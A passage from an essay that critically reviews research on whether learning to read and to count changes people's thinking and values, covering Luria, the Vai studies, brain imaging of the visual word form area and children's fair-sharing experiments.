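Luria was loyal to the Soviet project, but in 1934 a critic named Razmyslov condemned the theory as pseudo-scientific because it implied that people incapable of abstract thought were carrying out Soviet policy. Luria moved into clinical psychology, and his full account did not appear in Russian until 1974. By then the conditions he had studied no longer existed, so nobody could check it. Luria himself regarded the work as a long pilot study that nobody could repeat.

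### A failed replication in Chennai

Researchers could still test one of Luria's claims because it concerned ordinary visual illusions. He reported that people with more education saw more of them, and that some illusions did not work on people who could not read. According to a well-known story, he telegraphed Vygotsky that the Uzbeks had no illusions, and the Soviet authorities took this as a comment on their policies. The psychologist Kurt Koffka, who joined the second expedition, disagreed with Luria's interpretation.

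For *Do illiterates have illusions?*, Arunkumar, van Paridon and colleagues (2021) tested 161 people in Chennai, India, from complete non-readers to people with at least ten years of school. They recruited everyone through an organisation that works with the urban poor and matched the groups for age and social background. Each participant looked at pictures on a laptop and answered recorded yes-or-no questions in Tamil. One picture showed the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, and participants had to say whether the lines were the same length.

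The new study added control pictures, such as the same two lines without arrowheads, which can show when someone is answering at random. Someone confused by the laptop who presses buttons at random will call the lines in the illusion equal about half the time, while a person who sees the illusion will call them unequal. Judging by the illusions alone, researchers might think the confused person sees the lines more accurately, but that person will also get about half of the plain lines wrong.

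Arunkumar and colleagues found that better readers gave the expected answer somewhat more often on both kinds of picture, but found no clear sign that reading affected answers to the illusions in particular. In the first experiment, with 97 people, the estimate of this specific effect was too uncertain to rule out a small effect. In the second, with 64 people who answered aloud while the experimenter pressed the buttons, the estimate was almost exactly zero.

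The result is strong evidence against a large effect of literacy on these illusions. Luria's villagers may still have seen them differently from city people, because non-readers in Chennai live among straight walls and square corners, which may be what makes some of the illusions work. The result also doesn't tell us about the syllogisms. But it does show how an unfamiliar test can create what looks like a difference in the mind, and Luria's other tasks were at least as unfamiliar to the people who took them.

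### A script that people learn outside school

Other studies besides Luria's also failed to separate literacy from schooling. In the 1960s the psychologist Patricia Greenfield compared schooled and unschooled Wolof children in Senegal. The schoolchildren more readily switched from sorting objects by colour to sorting them by shape or use, and explained their choices in full sentences. Greenfield linked the difference to written language, but the children had learned to read at school, so other things they learned there could also explain it.

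Scribner and Cole (1978) studied the Vai of Liberia, among whom they could compare the effects of literacy with those of schooling. The Vai have their own script, invented about 150 years before the study, in which each sign stands for a syllable. People learn it from one another, without schools or professional teachers. In *Literacy without Schooling*, Scribner and Cole estimate that 20 to 25 percent of Vai men could read and write it. Some Vai had also been to formal schools.

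Scribner and Cole began by giving more than 700 adults questionnaires and tests, including sorting and reasoning tasks like those Greenfield had used. People with more years of school did better, but those who could read the Vai script and had not been to school did no better than non-readers. In further tests of how well people analysed language, readers were a little better at saying what was wrong with an ungrammatical Vai sentence but had no general advantage. People who did well on one of these tests were hardly more likely to do well on another.

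Scribner and Cole then changed their approach and watched what Vai readers did with the script. The readers mostly wrote letters, between one and forty a month. They also kept business accounts and lists of who had given what at a funeral, and a few kept diaries or wrote down family histories. Writing letters and lists exercises particular skills, so the researchers designed tests of those skills that did not involve reading.

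In one test, the researchers taught people a simple board game in which two players race counters across eight coloured stripes, moving according to the colour of a chip drawn from a cup. The participants then explained the game, without the board in front of them, to someone who had never seen it, and dictated a letter about it to somebody far away. Men who could read the script gave much more information, both in person and in the letter. They also nearly always began by saying what was coming, for instance that this was a game in which two people race and one wins. Vai letters open the same way. A farmer told them that a letter must first make the reader understand that it is there to inform him.

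Another test was based on a difficulty in reading Vai script, which has no spaces between words and does not mark tone, even though tone changes a word's meaning. Readers therefore say strings of syllables aloud in different ways until they hear a sentence. Scribner and Cole played recordings of sentences spoken slowly, with pauses either between words or between syllables. Practised readers did better than everyone else when the pauses came between syllables, but not when they came between words.

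These results make it unlikely that reading and writing by themselves produce abstract reasoning. They also weaken an argument Ong built on Luria's findings. Luria's non-readers had heard literate people talk without picking up their habits of thought, and Ong inferred that people must master writing themselves before it affects their thinking. The Vai readers had mastered writing but still sorted and reasoned like their neighbours.

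A defender of the literacy thesis could answer that the Vai used their script for only a few purposes. Scribner and Cole partly agree. They expect skills to spread more widely as people use writing for more things, and they think practice in criticising texts might bring some of the effects Olson predicted. The Vai study shows that a person can read and write for years without the general changes that Luria and Greenfield found in people who had been to school, but it doesn't show what happens in a society with libraries and newspapers.

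No one assigned Vai men to learn the script, so men who were already good at explaining things may have been keener to write letters. Such self-selection is less likely to explain the listening test, where only practised readers had an advantage, and only with syllables. It could also explain the effect of schooling. Some non-readers scored highly on each task, so none of these skills required literacy.

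Scribner and Cole attribute these results to practice. School gives pupils constant practice in treating a new problem as one of a general type and in answering questions about things they have never seen, so schooled people did well on syllogisms. Vai letter-writers get practice in making things clear to someone who is absent, and they did well on tasks that required this. Someone who has to explain a complicated family quarrel to an AI assistant before it can help may get some of the same practice as the letter-writers.

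### Values in the field studies

Neither Luria nor Scribner and Cole set out to measure values. Luria wrote that adults on the literacy courses encountered "new motives for action", and that the new economy brought new principles of life. His research plan covered perception, sorting, reasoning, imagination and self-description, but did not test what people wanted or thought worth protecting. The new motives come from his description of the revolution, not from his results.

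In *A reproduction of Luria's expedition to central Asia* (2018), Glozman and colleagues gave some of Luria's tests to 30 people from the north of Kamchatka, in the Russian Far East. Ten were nomadic herders and twenty lived in villages. To study their values, the researchers asked them to draw happiness, grief, a friend and an enemy, and analysed the titles they gave the drawings. People named a river or the tundra as a friend and a hunter in a helicopter as an enemy. None of them connected happiness with money, and some connected grief with bank credit.

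This study is very weak evidence about literacy because everyone in it had been to primary school, so there were no non-readers to compare. A fifth of the participants were children between 5 and 12. The contrast with people in central Russia, who do link happiness with money, comes from a separate study of people whose work, surroundings and prices are all different. The basic counts are also unclear. Glozman reports that 25 or 75 percent of the herders had certain difficulties, which is impossible in a group of ten unless some of them skipped those tests. The study's one useful comparison is that the herders were more inclined than the villagers to group things by practical situation. Both groups had the same level of schooling, so daily life also seems to affect how people sort things.

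The Vai would have been a better group to study for a change in values. Guests at a Vai funeral bring gifts of money or goods, which the family has to return later, and people who can write keep lists of who gave what. A researcher could have asked whether men who keep such lists care more about returning the exact amount than men who rely on memory, and whether they still care at a funeral where nobody has kept a list. If they did, that would suggest keeping exact records can lead people to value exactness for its own sake. If they were exact only when they had a list, the script would just have made it easier to meet an obligation they already felt.

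## What learning to read does to the brain

The Vai who could read their own script sorted objects and solved reasoning problems much as non-readers did. Brain scans show a change that such tests could have missed. Within months of starting lessons, a child's brain begins to respond to written words in a new way, and the response appears in nearly the same place whatever the script. This is some of the best evidence that a cultural cognitive technology physically changes the people who learn it, but its bearing on their values is much less clear.

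Since people cannot have evolved brain circuits for reading, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed *neuronal recycling*, the hypothesis that a new cultural skill takes over circuits that evolved for a related task, which for reading is recognising objects by sight. In a passage quoted in *A cultural side effect*, they write that the old circuits must be "sufficiently close to the required function and sufficiently plastic" to take on the new skill.

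The *visual word form area* lies on the underside of the brain, towards the back of the left half. In people who can read, it responds more to written words than to faces, houses or tools. *The balance between stability and plasticity of the visual word form area* (2026) distinguishes a rear part, which responds to the look of text, from a front part that is also sensitive to language. This location suits reading because the tissue connects to the language regions and processes fine detail at the centre of gaze.

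### What a scanner measures

Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). When brain tissue becomes more active, extra oxygen-rich blood flows to it over the next few seconds, and the scanner detects the change. It records the signal in small cubes called voxels, often about three millimetres across. Each voxel contains a huge number of neurons, so if a voxel responds to both words and hammers, the scan can't show whether the same neurons are responding to both.

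The signal means little without a comparison. In a typical study, people lie in the scanner and look at pictures of words, faces, houses and tools. They press a button when a target, such as a star, appears, which keeps them attentive without requiring them to read. Researchers then look for voxels that respond more to one kind of picture than to the others, and check whether the difference is larger in better readers.

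### People who learned to read as adults

Most early imaging studies compared people who had been to school with people who had not, so, like Luria, they had trouble separating the effects of reading from those of schooling. *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues, 2010) addressed this by including people who had missed school but learned to read as adults. The researchers scanned 63 Brazilian and Portuguese adults: 10 who could not read, 22 who had learned as adults, and 31 who had learned at school as children. Eleven of those 31 came from the same social background as the non-readers.

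Everyone also received spoken instructions in the scanner, such as to do a simple sum or press a button. The regions for calculation and hand movement responded similarly in all the groups, so inattention or confusion among the non-readers is unlikely to explain the other results.

The better people could read, the more strongly their word area responded to strings of letters. In readers, written sentences also activated most of the left-hemisphere network that handles speech. Regions at the back of the brain responded more to pictures of every kind in readers than in non-readers. The earliest visual area in the cortex responded more to horizontal checkerboards but not to vertical ones, which fits with years of looking along lines of print. A region that processes the sounds of speech responded about twice as strongly to spoken sentences in readers as in non-readers.

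Nearly all of these changes also appeared in people who had learned to read as adults. Dehaene and colleagues compared Brazilians who had learned as adults with Brazilians of similar background who had learned at school. Few differences remained after they allowed for reading speed, so most of the changes seem to come from reading rather than from childhood schooling. *A Systematic Review of MRI Neuroimaging for Education Research* describes a study that followed one adult learner. This person's word area at first responded equally to words, faces and checkerboards, but its response to words rose steadily as their reading improved.

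Huettig and Mishra (2014), in *How Literacy Acquisition Affects the Illiterate Mind*, doubt that anyone can fully separate the effects of reading from those of schooling, because every way of teaching people to read resembles school in some way. They are right, but adult literacy classes leave out most of a school education, such as years of lessons in other subjects. Studying adults who learn to read in these classes therefore narrows down the cause, even if it doesn't isolate reading completely.

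### Whether words push out faces

If reading takes over brain tissue that was already in use, the older use might suffer. Face recognition was the obvious candidate, since it relies on tissue right next to the word area. Dehaene and colleagues found that the word area responded less to faces in readers than in non-readers. The difference was clear between the ten non-readers and the eleven readers of similar background. It was less certain across all 63 people, where a trend at least that strong would appear about 9 percent of the time even if reading made no difference.

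The loss was also small and confined to one place. Reading made no difference at the spot where each person responded most to faces. The response was weaker only farther from that spot, as if learning to read had stopped the face region from spreading. People who had learned to read as adults showed little of this loss, so it may happen only while a child's visual system is still developing.

Dehaene and colleagues raised the possibility that people get worse at recognising faces as they get better at reading. But a weaker brain response to faces is hard to interpret. In the same paper, they reported that some regions responded less to speech in better readers, and suggested that this was because these readers found speech easier to understand. To find out whether a weaker response to faces reflects a loss of skill or a gain in efficiency, researchers have to test how well people recognise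 faces.

By 2014 the case that words and faces compete for space in the brain looked fairly strong. In *Let's face it*, Ventura (2014) cites a study in which four-year-olds who knew more letters and numbers had a weaker response to faces in the left hemisphere. He also cites evidence that the response to faces lies more to the right in normal readers than in children with dyslexia. He concludes that words compete with faces for space and push some of the face response into the right hemisphere.

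These studies mostly compared different people, though, and averaging across people can make brain regions seem to overlap even if they are separate in every individual. The face region and the word area are a few millimetres apart, and their positions vary slightly from person to person. Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, avoided this problem by scanning the same ten French six-year-olds six times, starting before their first year of school. Eight of them came back for a seventh scan a year later. During the scans, the children looked for the cartoon character Waldo among pictures of words, numbers, tools, houses, faces and bodies.

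Before school, no part of the children's visual cortex preferred words. A preference appeared two to four months after school began, in the same place as in adults. In scans from before the children could read, the same voxels had responded weakly to tools and bodies, and hardly at all to faces. They kept those weak responses after the response to words appeared, and the regions for faces, houses and tools did not shrink or move. Dehaene, who had helped propose the recycling hypothesis, revised it with his co-authors in light of this result. The revised hypothesis is that the response to words develops in tissue that has no strong preference yet, without changing established responses.

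Ten children is a small sample, and the researchers picked them partly for their ability to lie still, but a much larger study of adults reached a similar conclusion. Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction*, scanned people in India ranging from complete non-readers to fluent readers. Readers' brains responded no less strongly than non-readers' to pictures other than text. Their responses to letters and to faces were also more alike than those of non-readers, whereas one would expect them to be less alike if letters had displaced faces. In the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Learning to read boosts the visual brain*, co-author Falk Huettig describes the word area as "overlaid" on its neighbours.

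Unlike these researchers, Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues (2024), in *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, chose at random which children would be taught to read. They ran two-week summer camps for 48 American children aged about five. Half of the children learned letters and how to sound out short words, while the other half worked on spoken vocabulary, grammar and storytelling, with the same teachers and timetable. Before and after the camps, the researchers used magnetoencephalography to record the faint magnetic fields that active neurons produce. This method gives precise timing but does not clearly separate neighbouring brain regions.

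The two camps changed the children's brains differently. Compared with the spoken-language group, the letter group's response to words rose relative to its response to pictures of cars, but the groups did not clearly differ when words were compared with faces. Most of the gap came from an unexpected drop in the spoken-language group's response to words. If words took space from faces, the children whose response to words rose most should have had the largest drop in their response to faces, but in the letter group the two responses tended to rise together. Yeatman and colleagues point out that this could just mean that some children were more alert the second time.

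Thirty hours of lessons is not much, and neither group had yet developed a response specific to words. So the experiment is good evidence that lessons can quickly change the visual system, but only weak evidence about what happens over years. Yeatman and colleagues cite a study that followed schoolchildren for longer and found that parts of the regions that responded to limbs came to respond to words instead.

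Direct tests of face recognition don't support the idea of a loss either. In *Literacy acquisition facilitates inversion effects for faces*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed 15 readers and 15 non-readers from a village in central China pairs of pictures in succession and asked whether the two were the same. Readers were right about faces 81 percent of the time and non-readers 73 percent, while both groups scored 94 percent on houses. The readers had spent almost nine years at school on average, so schooling may explain their advantage. The French children's memory for faces improved with time at school, but reading speed did not predict the improvement once the researchers controlled for that time.

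Learning to read does seem to have a drawback involving mirror images. People normally treat an object and its mirror image as the same thing, since a cup is still a cup when its handle points the other way. Readers have to unlearn this for letters, or they will confuse *b* with *d*. According to *A cultural side effect*, the habit of telling mirror images apart carries over to familiar objects and interferes with judging whether two pictures show the same one.

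The evidence now favours the revised account, in which learning to read adds a response to words without destroying the response to faces. Over several years, the response to words may still take up tissue that other responses would have grown into. The 2010 finding about the edges of the face region and the finding about limbs both fit this possibility. But little evidence supports the stronger claim that learning to read makes people worse at recognising faces.

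### Alphabets and Chinese characters

Chinese is a good test of the claims Havelock and others made about the alphabet. Letters stand for single sounds, while Chinese characters stand for whole syllables that usually carry a meaning. If alphabetic writing produced a different kind of mind, one might expect the brain circuits used for reading to differ substantially between readers of Chinese and readers of alphabetic scripts.

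People use mostly the same brain areas to read different writing systems. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues note that every adult who has learned to read has a word area in the same part of the left hemisphere, whatever the writing system. In Popular Science's *Learning to read as an adult*, Huettig says that a core reading network is active for every script, and that Chinese also draws more on the right side of the brain. He thinks this is probably because Chinese characters are much more visually complex. Researchers who scanned ten people able to read both English and Chinese found that most of the word-specific patches in their brains behaved similarly for the two scripts. A few other patches responded to Chinese writing but not to English, and also responded to faces.

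Scripts may differ more in their effects on hearing. Learning an alphabet makes people notice that "cat" has three separate sounds, which may be why the response to speech was so much stronger in the readers Dehaene studied. The readers in India had learned the Hindi script, Devanagari, whose basic signs stand for a consonant together with a vowel. When researchers there played spoken sentences to readers and non-readers, they found no sign that reading changed the response to speech.

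These differences are tiny compared with the effects that Havelock credited to the alphabet. The scans show some additional activity for visually complex signs and a possible difference in how people process speech sounds. Neither is obviously connected to asking for a definition of justice. Huettig and Mishra also reviewed experiments on people's abilities and found no evidence that alphabets give their readers an intellectual advantage.

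Two scripts may have affected society differently even if their readers use similar brain circuits. Goody and Watt's point about difficult scripts concerns how many people learn to read, which cannot be tested by scanning only those who succeed. Brain imaging is evidence only against the idea that the alphabet itself gives each reader a special way of thinking.

### How Joseph Henrich uses the evidence

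The anthropologist Joseph Henrich opens *The WEIRDest People in the World*, his book on how Western psychology became unusual, with the effects of literacy on the brain. He makes the same argument in *Martin Luther Rewired Your Brain* (2021), an essay in Nautilus. He tells readers that learning to read has given them a specialised area for words, moved face recognition into the right hemisphere, made them less inclined to see things as wholes, improved their verbal memory and thickened the bundle of fibres joining the brain's two halves. He then treats their "poorer facial recognition" as needing a historical explanation.

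The evidence for a specialised area for reading is as strong as any in this field. The evidence that face processing shifts to the right hemisphere is less certain. In the French children, the right hemisphere did respond more to faces as they learned to read. Among the adults in the 2010 study, however, this response was stronger in people who lived in towns than in people who lived in the country, whatever their reading ability, perhaps because townspeople see more faces.

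Henrich's claim about seeing things as wholes also needs qualifying. In the experiments Ventura describes, people had to judge one half of a face or a house and ignore the other half, which distracted readers less than people who could not read. That suggests readers can focus on a part when the task calls for it, not that they have lost the ability to see the whole. Dehaene and colleagues raised poorer face recognition only as a question for future research, and the Chinese villagers who could read did better with faces than those who could not.

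Henrich's general point still holds after these corrections. The word area is enough to show that culture can alter people's brains without altering their genes. The example is a good opening for a book about cultural psychology because few readers will have noticed that learning to read changed their brains.

In Henrich's account, however, the change in values came before the change in the brain. Protestants came to believe that everyone should read the Bible, so they taught their children to read, and this changed the children's brains. The example therefore doesn't show that changes in the brain change people's values. To argue that literacy then made people more individualistic, for instance, Henrich would need evidence about what readers and non-readers cared about, which a thicker bundle of fibres doesn't provide.

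### From a changed circuit to a changed value

All lasting learning changes the brain somehow. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues list studies in which nearby visual tissue changed as people became experts on birds or cars, or learned to read music. A scan of a birdwatcher wouldn't show that learning to tell warblers apart had changed that person's morals. Birdwatchers may well care more about birds than other people do, but they probably cared before they became experts, and the scan would look the same if they hadn't.

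The same goes for reading. Rosa began paying her workers by the hour after her evening classes. If researchers had scanned her brain before and after the course, the second scan would have shown a stronger response to words, but not whether she changed the pay because of a new ability, a new belief or a new value.

Scanning other brain regions would not solve the problem. Some regions respond when people expect a reward, and a researcher might find that these regions responded more to fair divisions after a literacy course. But they also respond to money, food and praise, so Rosa might have a new value, or she might be pleased that she could finally do the sum. The same problem affects brain recordings of people who write with AI assistants.

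A change in a brain circuit does not always visibly affect even the skills closest to it. *The impact of learning to read on visual processing* reports a large study of children in which learning to read had no effect on scores in general tests of visual ability. People can also have a skill without its usual circuit. In *Intact reading ability despite lacking a canonical visual word form area*, Li, Kean and colleagues (2022) describe a person who was born without part of the left temporal lobe and lacks the usual word area, yet reads normally. If people can read without the usual circuit, finding that circuit in someone is a poor guide to what else has changed in that person.

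Timing is another reason to doubt that the word area has much to do with values. In the 2010 study, its response rose sharply between non-readers and people who had learned as adults, then levelled off, and among established readers it was no stronger in those who read better. Goody and Watt, Havelock and Ong all expected the important effects to come from long experience with texts, or from generations of it. The word area's response hardly differs between a slow reader and a scholar, so it cannot reflect those effects. If it did change values, the change should come within months of the first lessons and then stop.

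A study connecting the two would have to measure values directly. Researchers could randomly assign adults who cannot read to one of three courses of equal length. The first would teach them to read. In the second, a teacher would read the same texts aloud, and the third would teach something unrelated, such as first aid. Before and after the courses, the researchers would ask everyone to make choices like Rosa's. To avoid mistaking some other change for a new value, they would ask all the questions aloud, do any arithmetic for the participants, and vary the facts and consequences.

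If the values of people in the reading course changed no more than those of people who heard the texts read aloud, the content of the texts would be a more likely cause than any new brain circuit for recognising words. If they changed more, brain scans could help explain why. Researchers could check whether the people with the largest brain changes also had the largest changes in values, and whether the brain changes came first. Even then, large brain changes might only be a sign of who had worked hardest on the course. The experiment would probably be a fair test, since adults in the 2010 study who had learned to read late showed most of the same brain changes as people who had learned in childhood.

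## Experiments on counting, numeracy and fairness

Researchers have come closer to such an experiment with counting than with reading. They have asked children who can and cannot count to share out the same things, and have sometimes prompted children to count first to see if this changed their choices. They can find out whether a child can count with a short test. In some societies, the age at which children learn to count varies widely, so researchers can compare children of the same age who can and cannot count.

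### Exact number as a learned tool

The Pirahã adults who matched balloons to spools of thread did well only when they could line the two up. Frank and colleagues also asked Pirahã speakers how many spools they saw. When the researchers started with one spool and added more, everyone called the single spool *hói*, as if the word meant "one". When they started with ten and took spools away, speakers used *hói* for as many as six, so the word probably means something like "few". When people had to match a hidden set of spools, their errors grew with the size of the set and were typically about 15 percent of it.

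*Language as a Cognitive Technology* (Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson, 2008) found that English speakers who were kept from using number words to count made errors similar to the Pirahã's when matching objects. The difference between the two groups therefore seems to come from having number words as a tool rather than from the people themselves.

Learning number words does not teach people everything that schooled adults take for granted about numbers. In *Log or Linear?*, Dehaene, Izard and colleagues (2008) tested 33 adults and children of the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people in Brazil with few number words and little schooling. Each person saw a line on a screen with one dot at the left end and ten at the right, then pointed to where other numbers belonged. These numbers were presented as dots, tones or spoken words. Most people put the numbers in the right order but spaced the small ones farther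 apart, so that 3 or 4 fell near the middle of the line instead of 5 or 6. This is close to a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios take up equal space, so the distance from 1 to 2 is the same as from 4 to 8.

American adults evenly spaced numerals and sets of dots small enough to count. With tones and larger sets of dots, they too squeezed the larger numbers together. The Mundurucu with the most schooling spaced Portuguese numerals evenly but still squeezed the larger numbers together when given Mundurucu number words or dots. Schooling had given them a second way of treating quantities, which they used only with the numerals they had learned at school.

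Dehaene and colleagues point out that Western children can count for some time before they space numbers evenly, so counting alone does not produce even spacing. They suspect that even spacing comes from practice in measuring, adding and subtracting. If ideas of fairness depend on a tool in the same way, someone might insist on exact shares when paying wages from a tally sheet but still divide a cooked meal by eye.

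### The Tsimane' children and the banana pickers

The most direct evidence linking counting to fairness comes from the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. MIT News' *What counts as fair?* reports that their children usually learn to count between the ages of 5 and 8, whereas most American children can count by 4. For *Native Amazonian children forego egalitarianism in merit-based tasks when they learn to count*, Jara-Ettinger, Gibson and colleagues tested 70 children aged 3 to 12 from six communities.

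The researchers measured counting with the Give-N task. Each child had ten chips on a sheet of paper, and an experimenter first asked the child to move four of them to another sheet. The experimenter then asked for a larger number if the child got it right and a smaller one if not. The researchers classified children who could reliably produce sets of up to eight as full counters. Children who can recite number words but grab a handful when asked for five do not pass this test.

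An interpreter then told each child about two children who had gone to pick bananas. One worked very hard and brought back 18, while the other did not work hard and brought back 4. The participants had to say who had worked harder, and then divided either four or ten paper cookies between the two as a reward. Each participant made only one division.

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues left out nine children who could not say who had worked harder and five who gave the harder worker less than half. The other 56 divided the cookies as follows:

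| Could the child count? | Cookies | Split them equally | Gave the harder worker more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| No | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| Yes | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Yes | 10 | 3 | 8 |

Altogether, 17 of the 23 children who could count gave the harder worker more, compared with 14 of the 33 who could not. The main text of the accepted manuscript mistakenly reverses the figures for the non-counters, listing 14 equal splits and 19 merit-based ones. The children's individual answers, also included in the manuscript, show 19 equal splits and 14 merit-based ones. The reported statistical test fits these figures too, because with the reversed ones the gap between counters and non-counters could easily have arisen by chance.

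Jara-Ettinger told MIT News that counting had "a very strong effect". After allowing for age and the number of cookies, the best estimate is that the odds of rewarding the harder worker were between four and five times as high for children who could count as for those who couldn't. But the sample was small, and the margin of error runs from almost no difference to odds about nineteen times as high.

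Age does not seem to explain the result, because it was not predictive once the statistical model also included counting. Schooling is harder to rule out. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues found no clear effect of years in school, but they did not report a model that included both schooling and counting. In their data, the children who could count averaged 2.7 years of school and the others 1.3. School might teach children to respect what other people have earned, whether or not they learn to count there.

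The list allows a rough check of whether schooling explains the gap between children who could count and those who could not. Among children with one to three years of school, 10 of the 16 who could count rewarded the harder worker, compared with 9 of the 25 who could not. That gap is nearly as wide as in the full sample, so schooling probably does not account for most of it. With so few children, however, a gap this size could arise by chance. All seven children with four or more years of school could count and rewarded the harder worker.

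The children who could count did not work out exact shares either. Someone who brings back 18 of 22 bananas has earned about eight of ten cookies, but no child gave eight. The most common merit-based division among counters was seven and three. Counting seems to have helped them give one person clearly more.

Some of the children who seemed to reward merit may have been trying to split the cookies equally. Among non-counters with ten cookies, eleven children gave the harder worker five cookies, four gave six and three gave four. Four sixes and three fours are about what one would expect if some children aimed for five and missed. The researchers counted the sixes as rewarding merit and excluded the fours. If the sixes were mistakes, only one non-counter with ten cookies clearly rewarded the harder worker, and the effect of counting among children with ten cookies would be larger than it looks.

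### A new value or a way to act on an old one

Children care about merit before they can count, so counting cannot be what first makes them care. *Not just what you did, but how* (Jacobs, Flowers and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments that timed how long toddlers looked at a scene, since toddlers look longer at things they do not expect. By about 21 months, toddlers are surprised when two people get the same reward after doing different amounts of work. Three-year-olds who usually split things equally will give the larger of two cookies to the harder worker if no equal split is possible.

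Young children act on merit even when it leaves them with less. *Young Children Consider Merit when Sharing Resources with Others* (Kanngiesser and Warneken, 2012) reports an experiment in which three- and five-year-olds collected coins alongside a puppet, then divided the stickers that the coins earned. Children kept fewer stickers when they had done less of the work, although few gave away more than half. Teamwork may also matter. In *Meritocratic sharing is based on collaboration in 3-year-olds* (Hamann, Bender and Tomasello, 2014), one child in each pair ended up with three toys and the other with one. The child with three shared more if the partner had done the work that earned them, but only when the two had been working together.

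None of these children were Tsimane', and Jacobs and colleagues note that cultures differ in how much weight they give to merit. But a non-counter who gives the larger cookie to the harder worker must already think that work deserves a reward. This suggests that the Tsimane' result fits the first explanation of Rosa's change, a new ability to act on an old value. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues also lean toward this explanation, suggesting that children can tell who deserves more but cannot work out how many cookies to give each person, so they fall back on equal shares, which they understand and can produce.

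This explanation is incomplete, because a child can reward someone without counting, by pushing the bigger pile towards them. With only four cookies, giving three to one person and one to the other takes no arithmetic. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues reply that children may want a division they can justify exactly, and may distrust one made by eye. If so, the children cared about exactness before they could count, and counting gave them more ways to be exact.

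Learning to count may also have changed how much merit mattered to the children. A child who has just learned that every set has an exact size may start to see effort as something people can measure too, and give it more weight against equality. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues raise this possibility, and their experiment cannot rule it out because each child made only one choice.

Ready-made piles would help separate the two explanations, as they would in Rosa's case. A researcher could show non-counters one picture of the cookies split five and five and another split seven and three, and ask which is the right reward. If they still choose five and five more often than counters do, counting has probably changed what seems fair. The experiment with the larger cookie is already a partial test, but it has no equal option, so it shows that young children value merit, but not whether they value it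 more than equality.

The evidence suggests that counting mostly gave the children a way to act on a sense of fairness they already had. AI assistants can likewise do the counting for anyone who asks. A person who starts paying workers by the hour because an assistant does the sums may have the same values as before.

### Equal shares among American preschoolers

Children who could count made fewer equal splits in the Tsimane' study, but American children who can count make more of them. In *Solving the knowledge-behavior gap*, Chernyak, Sandham and colleagues (2016) asked 73 children aged two and a half to five and a half to divide four or six toys between two stuffed animals, and 92 others to share stickers with a puppet. In both experiments, children who passed the Give-N counting task were more likely to make an equal split, and age no longer predicted equal splits once the researchers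 controlled for counting ability.

The two results are compatible because neither stuffed animal had worked harder than the other, so an equal split was the obvious fair answer. Counting skill is associated with more equal shares when nobody has earned more, and with less equal shares when somebody has. This pattern makes sense if counting helps children reach whatever division they think is fair, and would be harder to explain if learning to count gave them a preference for equality or for merit.

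The unequal splits support this reading. Of 81 unequal divisions between a child and the puppet, 39 favoured the child and 42 favoured the puppet, whereas children who cared too little about fairness should have kept most of the stickers. Children who could count gave away no more stickers overall than those who could not, but their unequal divisions tended to be closer to half. The experimenter had told the children that the puppet was very sad, which may have made them more generous than usual.

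*Dissociable Mechanisms for Diverse Prosocial Behaviors* (Sohail, Dunfield and Chernyak, 2021) examined whether counting makes children more exact both when they share and when they help. Each of 85 children had ten stickers to share with one puppet. Another puppet had knocked over a box of ten stickers and needed five of them to finish a puzzle. Better counters shared more evenly with the first puppet, but they were no more likely to hand the other puppet exactly five. Counting skill also did not predict how many stickers children shared.

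The order of the tasks had a strong, unexpected effect. Counting ability predicted how evenly children shared only when they had helped with the puzzle first. When sharing came first, poor counters shared about as evenly as good ones. Sohail and colleagues suggest that helping had turned the poor counters' attention away from numbers. If so, part of the apparent effect of counting ability may depend on whether children are thinking about quantity.

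These comparisons don't show whether children become fairer because of something else that develops at the same age, such as the ability to imagine how other people feel. *Perspective taking as a mechanism for children's developing preferences for equitable distributions* mentions an experiment in which three- to six-year-olds gave more after thinking about how an unequal division would make people feel.

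An intervention can show whether counting affects sharing better than a comparison can. *A counting intervention promotes fair sharing in preschoolers* (Chernyak, Harris and Cordes, 2022) reports two studies with a total of 316 children. The children shared stickers, spent five minutes on either a counting exercise or a control task, and then shared again. Those who had practised counting shared more fairly the second time. Number knowledge also predicted fair sharing after the researchers controlled for age, working memory and self-control.

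According to UC Irvine's news release about the research (2022), the first study used cards with animals on them, and some children may not have seen what these had to do with stickers. In the second study, the researchers made the exercise more like the sharing game and had children count the stickers during the final round. Chernyak called counting "a behavioral tool" for fair sharing. Because the children counted for only five minutes, it is much more likely that counting helped them notice when their piles were uneven than that it made them care more about fairness.

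### When counting changes a judgement

In other experiments, children judged how someone else shared. These experiments come closer to measuring values, because the children did not have to divide anything themselves.

In *Counting promotes proportional moral evaluation in preschool-aged children*, Chernyak, Turnbull and colleagues (2020) asked 130 preschoolers which of two animals was nicer. In the hardest case, one animal had two stickers and gave one, while the other had eight and gave two. Most of the children chose the animal that gave more stickers, whereas adults tend to admire the one that gave half of what it had. Children who had counted both what each animal started with and what it gave favoured the poorer animal more than children who had not counted. Counting only the starting amounts made no clear difference.

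The researchers conclude that counting helps children judge generosity by proportion. But the effect did not clearly differ between the cases, even though in one of them both animals had given exactly half, so someone judging only by proportion would have had no reason to prefer the poorer one. Counting may instead have made the children notice who had less, and sympathise. Children who saw the animals share playdough also favoured the poorer one more, without counting anything. Either way, the children were giving more weight to something they could already see, which resembles the third explanation of Rosa's change. Nobody tested whether this lasted beyond the session.

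Jacobs and colleagues studied whether children care how a person arrives at a division. They showed four- to six-year-olds videos of two teachers who each gave seven cookies to a hard-working puppet and three to a lazier one. One teacher counted out the cookies one at a time, while the other looked at the pile and split it with a sweep of the hands. Of 48 children, 35 said the teacher who counted was fairer. In another experiment, the teacher who didn't count had to lift ten notebooks off the box of cookies first, so that both teachers made the same number of movements. Of 40 children, 28 still chose the teacher who counted.

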